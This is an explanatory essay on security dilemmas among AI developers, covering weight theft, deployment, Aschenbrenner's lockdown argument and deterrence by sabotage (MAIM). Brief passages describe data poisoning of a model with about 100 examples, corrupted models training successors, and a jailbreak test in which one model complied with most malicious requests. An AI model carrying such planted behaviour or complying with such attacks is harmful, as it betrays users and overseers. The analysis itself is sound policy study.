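# Security dilemmas in AI development: what deployment teaches rivals and how the threat of weight theft changes defence

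## The security dilemma and what an AI developer has to lose

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, so that they respond in kind. International relations scholars use the idea to explain how governments that would all prefer peace can still arm against one another and sometimes fight. It applies to artificial intelligence because a developer that deploys a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, shows rivals something of what the model can do. Even if the developer keeps the model out of sight, a rival that copies the model weights, a large file of numbers, can run the model too. Most of these developers are companies, but the states that host them also have a stake in what rivals learn or steal.

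### How self-defence alarms others

Herz (1950) named the dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. He started from anarchy in the technical sense, where groups live side by side with no higher authority over them. Each group has to worry that another will attack or dominate it, so it gathers power. This makes its neighbours less secure, so they prepare for the worst, and because nobody ever feels entirely safe, they all keep gathering power. This can happen even if no group is greedy. Herz thought the atomic standoff of his own day was an extreme case of a very old problem.

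Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasted this with life inside a country. A householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars, but states seldom have such a harmless way to protect themselves. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid any coast, cut off any trade and isolate any colony. When Germany built a fleet before the First World War, the British called it a weapon aimed at them. Jervis agreed that the fleet was directed against Britain, but added that the British often overlooked that German trade and colonies were already at the mercy of the Royal Navy.

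The severity of the security dilemma depends on what a state loses if it holds back and its rival does not. A state that could survive that outcome can wait to see what its rival does. Jervis's example is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union pulled ahead, while supporters believed catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets got the bomb first. People today disagree in much the same way about how much a few months' lead in AI is worth.

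### Two variables, four worlds

Jervis argues that two variables determine whether making one state safer necessarily makes another less safe. The first is the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attacking or defending takes fewer resources with the available technology. The second is whether an observer can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one.

The balance affects arms races through cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that either state can cancel each dollar its rival adds by spending fifty cents. One state adds a dollar, the other responds with fifty cents, the first responds with twenty-five, and the responses keep shrinking until the total reaches about two dollars. If it costs two dollars to cancel one, spending doubles with each response, from $1 to $2 to $4 to $8, until one side runs out of money. The balance also matters in a crisis, when each side's forces are already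 fixed. If striking first gives an advantage, a state that merely fears an attack has a reason to launch one.

Nuclear missiles show why being able to tell offensive from defensive postures matters as much. A land-based missile can destroy a city in retaliation, or it can destroy the other side's missiles before they launch. Its owner may want it only for retaliation, but the rival cannot know this and builds more of its own. Jervis judged submarine-based missiles probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets. More importantly, they cannot find the other side's submarines, which takes anti-submarine forces. So each side can build as many submarine missiles as it likes without threatening the other's, and a state that wants to show restraint can give up anti-submarine research. But Jervis admits that a state may want that research simply to learn how exposed its own submarines are.

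Combining the two variables gives four worlds. The table describes each one and the nuclear arrangement that comes closest to it.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states behave like aggressors, arms races are likely, and a crisis tempts both sides to strike first. *Vulnerable missiles aimed at each other.* | The dilemma persists in a milder form. Each side gains more safety from its arms than the other loses. *Land-based missiles that are hard to destroy.* |
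| **Postures can be told apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. A state that buys offensive arms gives warning of its aims. *Submarine missiles, with good means of hunting submarines.* | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms. *Submarine missiles that nobody can find.* |

Jervis thought that for most of history defence had the advantage, but offensive and defensive preparations were hard to tell apart. His account of 1914 is a warning for anyone applying his scheme to a new technology, because European leaders acted on mistaken beliefs about their weapons. They thought that offence had a great advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive preparations, so they acted as though they lived in what he called the doubly dangerous world. Trenches and machine guns soon showed that defence was far stronger. Jervis argues that if the leaders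 had understood the weapons they already had, they could have lived in the doubly stable world, where defence has the advantage and can be told apart from offence.

Rosato (2026) doubts that technology makes this much difference. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, he argues that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always drives them to compete. On this view, no improvement in defences will end a rivalry over AI, though it might still change who wins. If Jervis is right, however, the cell AI belongs in matters a great deal, and a state could try to move from one cell to another.

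### Two readings of a rival that arms

A government that sees a rival arming can try to reassure it or stand firm against it. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* sets out two accounts of how wars start, which support opposite responses.

In the spiral model, one state threatens or punishes another to improve its behaviour, but the target becomes frightened or angry and acts more aggressively. The first state concludes that it was too mild and adds more pressure, until two countries with only minor differences are close to war. The remedy is conciliation. In the deterrence model, the mistake is to concede. The other state attributes the concession to fear and asks for more. When the conceding state finally means its warnings, the other dismisses them and goes too far, so the remedy is to stand firm from the beginning.

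The same policy can therefore prevent a war under one model and cause it under the other. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, traced the split between Cold War scholars over the two models to their different readings of Soviet intentions, not to their values or general theories. Evidence about intentions tends to arrive late or never. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, pointed out that states have gone to war after both overestimating and underestimating a rival's hostility. The appeasers of the 1930s plainly misread Hitler, but historians still cannot say whether Britain read Germany correctly before 1914.

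The handout offers some tests for choosing: whether the rival has aims beyond those it declares, whether it regards its own demands as legitimate, how strong it is, and whether what it wants is cumulative, meaning that possession makes it easier to take more. Much of what states compete for in AI looks cumulative, because a rival that gains advanced chips or research know-how can use them to build the next model. That strengthens the case for firmness, but only against a rival with large aims.

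Real rivals may fit neither model. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, criticised both models for overlooking states that are greedy and insecure at once. Pressure makes such a state more fearful, while concessions encourage it to seek more, so a government facing one may need a policy that neither model recommends.

Another handout from MIT OpenCourseWare uses the term "spiral model" only for conflicts fuelled by misperception, and distinguishes these from spirals that arise from security competition itself. The distinction matters here because better information should calm two states that misjudge each other's AI programmes, but it will not help much if each sees the other's programme accurately and is right to find it threatening.

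### When breaking in is a defensive move

Computer networks make defence and offence unusually hard to tell apart. Buchanan (2017) argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that two states that mean each other no harm but do not trust each other will often find it prudent to break into each other's systems.

One of Buchanan's cases comes from documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. Chinese hackers had been getting into American networks, and the agency's defenders asked its own hackers for help against one group, code-named BYZANTINE CANDOR. According to Buchanan, the NSA's hackers worked back through the infrastructure the group used and got into five of the computers it launched operations from. They found the source code of new tools and information on future targets, including biographies of senior White House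 officials. Defenders could use this to prepare for attacks before they happened.

The purpose was defensive, but there is no reason to expect the owner of those five computers to believe that. Someone who discovers an intruder learns that a foreign state has access, but little about why the state wants it. The book also argues, according to Lawfare's review, that a state that wants cyberweapons has to get into foreign networks in advance. This makes an intruder's purpose even harder to judge, because nervous and aggressive states both go in early and may well leave the same traces.

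Buchanan does not claim that every intrusion is a crisis. Governments have long accepted that others spy on them, although they would regard foreign troops stationed uninvited on their soil as an invasion, whatever the troops' mission. The danger arises when access gained for spying could also be used to cause damage. For example, a government that breaks into a foreign AI laboratory to learn how far its research has progressed may be a few steps from copying the weights or sabotaging a training run.

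### What a developer holds

The three kinds of asset that matter most here are the weights, the algorithmic insights and the model's outputs. They differ in size, in how many people need them and in how they can get out.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Together with the model's architecture, the design of its network, they are enough to run it. In a report on securing weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) put the size of frontier models in the terabyte range. A trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, for example, take up two terabytes. A few ordinary drives can hold that much data, though a network monitor might notice the transfer. The machines that answer users' requests need the weights constantly, but hardly anyone needs to read the whole file. A developer can therefore put the weights behind an interface that lets people use them without copying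 them. An outsider who breaks into the network, or an insider with enough access, could still take a copy.

Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain why these are much harder to contain. They are spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and employees' memories, and a valuable one may amount to a few lines of code. A short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give it away. Researchers need this knowledge to do their jobs, and they take it with them when they change employers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main remedy, so that few people ever hold a complete insight. At the stricter levels, this restricts ordinary research practice through isolated facilities and limits on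 remote work and travel.

Outputs are whatever the model produces, such as text, code, images or the actions of a software agent. A single answer may take up a few kilobytes. Every customer needs outputs, so the developer sends them out, usually for money. An outsider who collects enough of them can use them to train another model, a technique called distillation.

RAND singled out the weights partly because they contain the result of the computing power, data and many algorithmic improvements that go into training a frontier model. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone reproducing those weights without stealing them would need the same resources as the original developer, while a thief needs only the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and hardware for inference, which means running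 the trained model to produce outputs. RAND estimated that inference costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), which is about 750 words.

At that price, the sum reported for training GPT-4 would pay for roughly 15.6 trillion tokens of output. The comparison slightly understates the thief's costs, because a price per token assumes that suitable machines are already running, and a group without them would have to buy or rent them. The figures are also for 2023 models, so they don't indicate what either side would pay now. They do show that a thief pays only to use a model that its owner paid to train.

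RAND also focused on weights because they are the asset a developer has the best chance of defending. The architecture is a much smaller piece of information that an engineer can memorise, and many more people need to know it. Training data often come from public websites or commercial sellers, so the developer never had exclusive control of them. A developer with perfectly secure weights could still lose its research methods if an employee revealed them in conversation.

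### Forms of deployment

Deployment means putting a model to use, and much of it happens without a public launch. Forms of deployment differ in who can see the outputs and where copies of the weights end up.

| Form | Who sees the outputs | Where the weights are |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff and software | The developer's own or rented servers |
| Limited release | Selected customers or testers | Usually the same servers |
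| Online interface (API) or app | Anyone the developer accepts as a user | Servers with a permanent connection to the outside |
| On a customer's machines | The customer | Hardware that the developer does not fully control |
| In the field, as in a vehicle or a drone | Operators, and anyone who can watch the device at work | On the device, or on a server it talks to |
| Open release | Everyone | Wherever anyone has downloaded them |

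Using a model only internally keeps its outputs away from outsiders, but the weights can still be stolen because they must be on working machines for staff to use the model. Offering the model through an online interface makes the weights harder to protect. RAND stresses that customers expect the model to be available at all hours, which limits how far a developer can isolate the computers that run it. If the model runs on devices in the field, an adversary who captures a device may also recover the weights stored on it.

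Open release differs from the other options because it cannot be undone. RAND notes that once anyone may download the weights, securing particular copies no longer has any value. A leak can have the same effect without the developer's consent. By 2024, RAND had counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

### The dilemma in AI terms

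Suppose two states each have a frontier AI developer, and neither state plans to attack the other. One developer trains a model well ahead of anything its rival has.

If the developer deploys the model widely, people in the other state can use it, test it and record its answers. They learn which tasks are now possible, which helps even a team that doesn't know how the developer achieved them. If the developer keeps the model for internal use, they can see little beyond chip purchases, new data centres and researchers who stop publishing. Their government has to guess the model's capabilities, and the more it would lose by underestimating them, the more reason it has to guess high. It may then speed up its own programme, or break into the developer's network to find out. Even an accurate picture of the model's capabilities would not show how its owner intends to use it. A system that is good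 at finding software flaws can help its owner repair or exploit them, so much of frontier AI falls on the side of Jervis's second variable where offensive and defensive postures look alike.

In the naval race, Germany could not acquire a British battleship by copying it, but a state that steals a rival's weights gets a working version of the rival's model. The leader's lead on that model then shrinks to the time the thief needs to get the copy running. Every advance therefore makes the leader stronger but also makes its weights more worth stealing, even if the model is secret. The leader has good defensive reasons to tighten its security and spy on likely thieves. Its rival, which cannot see what the tighter security hides and may find the spies in its own network, has to decide whether the leader is protecting a model or preparing to use it.

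## The case for guarding the weights to keep the lead

One response to the dilemma is to accept the rivalry and try to keep the United States, its allies or their companies ahead of China in AI. Its supporters think this requires protecting the weights from theft. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, first set out this view in full in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length series of essays. The series includes *Lock Down the Labs*, on security; *The Free World Must Prevail*, on the contest with China; and *The Project*, on the role of government.

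The argument has four premises: advanced AI brings military and economic power, a rival will not hold back, a lead gives its holder time for safety work and bargaining, and theft of the weights can suddenly end that lead. Later writers accept weaker versions of some of these premises and disagree about what follows from them.

### Power from a short lead

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the smartest humans, to work as a vast corps of automated scientists that makes a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when American-led forces had a technological lead of twenty to thirty years over an Iraqi army of similar size. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

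At ten years of progress per calendar year, a lead of two or three years would amount to 20 or 30 years of progress, as large as the gap in the Gulf War. Aschenbrenner thinks such a lead might even let the leader find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces. This argument depends on the rate of progress. If a century of progress took thirty years instead of ten, a two-year lead would amount to only six or seven years of progress. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) questions the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to do most knowledge work as well as people, could arrive by 2027.

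Other arguments for keeping the lead assume less. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a Hoover Institution essay, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) take no position on when AGI might arrive. They want democracies to stay ahead because an enemy with advanced models could surprise them. An OpenAI paper on international security points out that broad technological and economic shifts have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have.

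Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives a more immediate example. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. This could happen without superintelligence if, for a period, one side could find flaws that the other had not yet repaired.

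### A rival that will not wait

Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, but he argues that China could compete if it chose to and that the United States should plan for this. He expects power to limit the largest data centres more than chips will, and in the decade before he wrote, China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He thinks China could steal any algorithms it lacked.

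Zelikow and colleagues also warned Americans not to assume they were far ahead, noting that the best openly released model of late 2024 might be Chinese. As evidence of military interest, Anthropic says the People's Liberation Army already buys commercial AI and has used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles.

Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty in which both sides agreed to hold back would last. Arms control worked in the 1980s, he says, because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so a cheat who secretly built more gained little. In AI, a cheat might gain a decisive advantage within months. This objection is only as strong as the first premise, because cheating gains less if a short lead is worth less.

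### Time to spend

Advocates of guarding the weights value a lead partly because the leading developer can give some of it up. Aschenbrenner imagines a developer pausing for six months during an "intelligence explosion", when AI is rapidly building better AI, to check that it can still control its systems. If its rival keeps going at the same pace, a developer with a two-year lead would still be eighteen months ahead after the pause, but one with a two-month lead would be four months behind and so probably wouldn't pause at all.

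Anthropic expects the same pressure well before that stage. In a close race, companies release models sooner and skip precautions, while governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also thinks it matters who leads, because only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, tested models with a common technique for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and would gain from policies that hold them back, which is a reason to treat its recommendations with caution but not to doubt the government's test results.

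However, having a lead does not make a developer careful. If several American companies are ahead of China but level with one another, none of them can safely stop alone. This is one of Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting them in a single national effort.

A lead is also useful in bargaining. Aschenbrenner would wait until the United States was clearly going to win, then offer not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of AI, in return for common safety rules and limits on proliferation. Anthropic supports talks on AI safety now, but believes they will go best if the United States has a large advantage. In May 2026 it put the American lead at several months or more, and thought that tighter chip controls and action against distillation might extend it to between 12 and 24 months.

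The argument is weakest for the period before the outcome is clear. Aschenbrenner himself expects states to be strongly tempted to disable a rival's data centres before the rival's lead becomes permanent. The lead that is meant to persuade China to negotiate could therefore first give it a reason to attack.

### What a theft would undo

Aschenbrenner worried most about the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, on the eve of an intelligence explosion. A country that had been well behind could put copies to work at once and start its own intelligence explosion. He thought the weights of 2024 were worth little by comparison, since a thief who had GPT-4 would still lack the recipe for building it. But he expected protection against theft by states to take years to develop, so he thought the work had to begin long before any model was valuable enough to justify it.

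In the meantime he considered algorithmic secrets more urgent. He estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year. A two-year lead in methods would then be worth ten times as much computing power, and a four-year lead a hundred times. He thought American export controls on chips had raised Chinese laboratories' computing costs perhaps threefold, so on his figures a single year of leaked methods would cancel the effect.

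Aschenbrenner disputes the claim that stolen methods are useless without the experience of the people who developed them. He argues that Chinese engineers already know how to manage large training runs, and that what they might lack, such as the right architecture, could be explained in an hour's phone call. He predicted that crucial breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months unless security improved rapidly. That period ended in June 2026, but careful theft leaves no public trace, so it is hard to say whether he was right.

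Anthropic's first priority is controlling access to chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate on its behalf, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's success in coming close to American models at lower cost made chip controls more important. Chip controls and weight security support each other. The controls make it expensive to train a model, and a thief avoids that expense. But the thief still needs chips to run the stolen model, so the controls limit how much work the model can do.

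### The models nobody outside can use

A developer that withholds its best models to protect its lead makes its security problem worse, as AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) explains. Models spend months inside a company before release, and some may never come out. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had reached gold-medal standard in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and it planned to keep that one internal for months. A thief who waits for the public release gets a model that its owner may already have surpassed, so a thief who wants to draw level has to take the internal one.

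Companies also have a growing reason to keep such models to themselves. Selling access to a system that speeds up AI research would help competitors too, so companies may give outsiders the least access to their most valuable models. Someone who stole the weights of such a model could use it to do AI research as well as sell it as a product.

An intruder could also change a model instead of copying it. AI Frontiers cites a 2023 study in which researchers manipulated a model's output by adding as few as 100 poisoned examples to its training data. If a corrupted model helps train its successor, the successor could be corrupted too. Secrecy makes tampering harder for outsiders to catch, because neither the public nor independent auditors can examine the model.

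The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* warns that Chinese hackers could know more about America's internal models than American security officials do. It recommends that the government work closely enough with developers to learn what those models can do. AI Frontiers proposes requiring companies to disclose their most capable internal systems and how they protect them.

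Zelikow and colleagues would by default oppose the open release of frontier weights that have not been independently tested, partly because adversaries could use them to catch up more cheaply. But they accept that adversaries might also steal closed weights, so they conclude that limits on open release must be accompanied by better security at companies that keep their weights closed.

### Whether to slow down

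The strictest protection would change how AI researchers work. Aschenbrenner's list includes data centres with no connection to outside networks, offices built for classified work, constant monitoring of staff and approval by several people before anyone runs code. He accepts that this would slow American laboratories, but argues that working at 90% of full speed and keeping the results as a national advantage is better than working at full speed and having everything stolen.

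This comparison assumes that thieves would otherwise take everything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader makes twelve months of progress in a year while its rival makes six, so the gap grows by six months. Security that slows the leader by 10% reduces this growth to 4.8 months. Even if the security works perfectly, it leaves the leader further ahead only if theft would otherwise have erased more than a fifth of the six-month gain. If security halves the leader's speed, the gap stops growing.

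The case depends heavily on how much security slows research, and *Situational Awareness* gives 10% only as an illustration. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that security good enough to stop a state would greatly slow research on both safety and capabilities. Aschenbrenner argues that the government will eventually insist on such measures anyway, and that laboratories will lose less time by introducing them gradually than by adopting them all at once on the brink of superintelligence.

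Competition makes it hard for any company to tighten security first. A developer that isolates its networks slows its own work and may lose staff to less restrictive employers, while the country as a whole gets much of the benefit. Binding rules would spread the burden across companies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants the law to require every company that develops advanced models to protect its weights strongly and test its defences with regular simulated attacks. These rules would stop American companies from undercutting one another on security, but they would still lose time to a foreign rival that did not follow the rules.

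### Who should do the guarding

All of these writers want government help, because companies lack the intelligence agencies' knowledge of how states attack. They disagree about how much government control should come with that help. Aschenbrenner reports one unnamed expert's estimate that, even if companies made an all-out effort to protect the weights, China could probably still copy them if this were its top priority. In the expert's view, getting the chance below 10% would take something close to a government project.

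He expects such a project by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred core researchers at a secure site. He does not think it has to mean outright nationalisation, because the companies might take part as contractors, much as Boeing works for the Pentagon. Besides security, he wants the project so that no chief executive has sole command of what might be the most powerful weapon in existence.

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* asks which hard step a secret project would deny to China, given how cheaply some of the software around the models has been built. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, warns that a national project would be difficult to set up and secure.

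Zelikow and colleagues prefer a partnership in which private companies do most of the work. They see no prospect of public institutions matching the companies' capital and staff. They advise against relying on nationalisation or blunt coercion, although they note that the Defense Production Act already lets a president compel firms to take part. They add that the best researchers come from many countries, and that enough of them will have to believe the work protects more than one country. On security they follow RAND, which found that its highest level of protection, meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, does not seem feasible without significant government help.

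The Cipher Brief and AI Frontiers propose lighter forms of help. Both recommend that intelligence agencies warn developers about foreign operations against them. The Cipher Brief also recommends voluntary guidelines and a single federal agency to lead the work, while AI Frontiers suggests exercises that simulate an attack by a state.

Members of Congress have so far mostly asked questions. In April 2026, senators wrote to nine technology companies to ask whether they could stop Chinese actors from stealing their models (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reported that the senators also asked how many Chinese nationals each company employed and how many of them had access to weights.

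Democrats have raised the concern too. At a hearing that month, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, pressed witnesses on the implications of distillation. The committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses* (2026) described the subject of the hearing as China's campaign to steal America's AI edge.

### Does the argument create the enemy it fears?

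Critics say that people who make this case assume hostile intent and so help to bring it about. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Amodei ignores the security dilemma and makes an arms race more likely by stressing hostility to China. *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024) makes a similar charge against *Situational Awareness*, in which Aschenbrenner presents the race as a fact that Americans have to face. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a matter of national survival encourages governments to treat it as one.

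The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the sweeping chip controls of October 2022 partly to American officials' belief that China might misuse AGI if it got there first.

Supporters of guarding the weights reply that rivals already spy, whatever the leader says or does. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* cites an FBI director's statement that China's hacking programme is larger than those of every major nation combined. It also describes a Chinese national at Google whom American prosecutors accused of copying AI code in 2022 and 2023, before the essay appeared.

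More recent accusations concern the models' outputs. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of collecting 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In July 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026) said that China had intensified distillation and the theft of intellectual property.

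These cases are a good reason to guard the weights, but they do not establish what China wants. The Google employee went on to start companies of his own, so his case does not show that a government sent him. Much of the other activity came after the chip controls, which gave Chinese laboratories a new reason to take what they could no longer easily build. Buchanan's work on network spying suggests that even intrusions a state certainly ordered could come from fear as easily as from ambition.

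A developer can justify better security for its weights without knowing why someone might steal them, since a theft motivated by fear does as much damage as one motivated by greed. This argument is much less useful for defending the lead itself. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have an advantage that might let it destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent, and even a Chinese government with no aggressive aims would have good reason to fear that.

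## The case for deterrence and for mutual restraint

People who want to guard the weights still aim to win, and they treat a rival's fear of their lead as a danger to manage along the way. Other writers think this fear makes winning the wrong goal. Some of these writers propose that states deter bids for dominance by threatening to sabotage one another's AI projects. Others argue that it is in states' own interests not to build superintelligence for now. Both proposals require rivals to see much of each other's work, which strict security tends to prevent.

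### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without suffering a devastating reply. The paper argues that a state has reason to stop a rival's superintelligence project because the rival would either lose control of the system, endangering everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. A government that bids for dominance should therefore expect others to disable its project before it is finished, and that expectation may be enough to deter it.

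Intelligence agencies first find out what a rival is building by getting into workplace messages, staff phones and facilities. If the project looks threatening, they can demand inspections, backed by the threat of attack. If the rival refuses, they can launch increasingly serious attacks, starting with covert ones. An insider might tamper with the training data, or hackers might make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs poorly. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the owner may blame bad luck. The next step is open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, followed by physical attacks on data centres and power plants, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary.

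Their example of an escalation ladder puts stealing the weights on the same rung as covertly sabotaging a training run, even though sabotage slows the leader down and theft helps the rival catch up.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes the relationship between the AI powers, because nobody can fully protect a large project. Missiles can destroy any data centre above ground. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. A rival could still recruit insiders or sabotage the site during construction.

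They also want to preserve this vulnerability. Their precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that neither could strike first and survive the retaliation. AI powers would similarly agree not to fortify their data centres. They would also make clear what each step on the escalation ladder means, build large data centres far from cities, and allow enough inspection that nobody attacks a site that only serves ordinary customers.

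The nuclear comparison omits a difference in timing. A nuclear power has to retaliate only after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM a state has to act against a project that has not yet harmed anyone and decide when that project has gone too far.

### Secure weights, exposed projects

Threats of sabotage do little to deter terrorists, who could use a capable model to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want to keep the technology out of terrorists' hands. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, and developers would protect the weights of dangerous models. The strategy requires security that prevents terrorists from stealing the weights but still leaves states able to sabotage the projects that hold them.

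Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that deterrence requires security at the main projects to be strong enough to stop models spreading to non-state actors, but weak enough for countries to see and disrupt each other's progress. They leave open whether real projects will meet this condition. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier AI development.

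It would be hard for a developer to protect its weights from theft and still leave its project exposed to sabotage by rival states by adjusting network security alone. A software flaw that lets in a foreign intelligence service can also let in a criminal group that discovers or buys it. Doing both is easier if states rely on attacks that don't require access to the weights, such as cutting a data centre's power.

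However, strong network security would also shut out most covert sabotage and much espionage. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think this could well happen, partly because a large project could use many copies of its own AI to find and fix flaws. If cyberattacks and other sabotage stopped working, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles. Better protection for the weights could therefore make MAIM more dangerous without ending it.

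### Whether the threat would hold

Barnett and Scher worry most about whether rivals can see each other's projects. They think rivals can probably see and disrupt them today, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but this could change. They rate the risk of war as high both in a world of mutual sabotage threats and under an American national project. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high under the national project but medium under sabotage threats, because the threats would slow development. These are the judgements of two people who prefer a halt, which they rate as low on both risks.

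The visibility problem gets worse if computing disperses. Sabotage works best against a few large data centres, but better algorithms and chips reduce the computing power needed for a given model, and developers are learning to spread training across many sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence could delay progress but probably not halt it permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the standoff would be temporary, and expect states to use the time to improve transparency and agree on ways to check on each other. They suggest, while admitting the idea is speculative, that AI inspectors could examine code on site and report only whether a facility was complying. This might still work once development needed less centralised computing. But inspections would make MAIM depend on cooperation, and much of its appeal is that it needs no long treaty negotiations.

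Escalation is the other main worry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a state that considers firing missiles at a rival's data centre because it wrongly believes the rival is training the most advanced model yet there. The state might make this mistake because the rival has begun to hide its work. Hendrycks and colleagues propose agreeing in advance what each kind of attack means, and developing better cyberattacks so that nobody needs missiles. The proposal would reduce misunderstandings about an attack once it happens, but states could still misjudge whether a project warrants one. It also relies on cyberattacks severely damaging a chosen target, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note has been rare even in wars involving states with strong cyber forces.

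There is also doubt about whether states would carry out the threat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Rendall et al. find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they add that the United States did risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and that an obvious intelligence explosion might persuade a government to take the same risk. If so, the threat would seem empty while a project was getting started and become believable only when it was nearly finished. It would then do little to discourage the project and could still lead to an attack.

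Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence despite these objections. It could allow time for safety research and for agreements. An unrestrained race also raises the risk of nuclear escalation, and they cannot say whether that risk is greater than the risk from deterrence.

### A race worth winning invites attack

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who holds two assumptions made by advocates of racing to build superintelligence should expect a race to be disastrous. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman do not defend either assumption.

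The advantage would be decisive only if it arrived quickly, before rivals could build their own systems or interfere. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, because the leader could not dominate a state that can still destroy its cities. A rival that expects the leader to gain such an advantage may see a limited attack on data centres or chip factories as less dangerous than waiting, especially if it can use cyber or conventional weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI races in which the states that fell behind regularly went to war.

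The rival might instead try to keep up by stealing research and weights. If this works, the leader gains little from racing because the rival keeps pace. But if security prevents the theft, the rival loses a nonviolent way to catch up and has more reason to attack. Strict security also tends to concentrate a project in one place, where a single strike could destroy it.

Katzke and Futerman see three ways a leader might escape attack by a rival. The rival might not realise what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race. The leader might hide its progress, but data centres, energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Or the rival might see no need to attack because it expects to win, but then the race would be close, and the leader would not have the spare time for safety work that Aschenbrenner wants a lead to provide.

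The dilemma is less severe if espionage only partly works, leaving the rival behind but not desperate. The argument is also weaker if superintelligence would not be decisive, although so is the case for racing. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear power. In his view, the target could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

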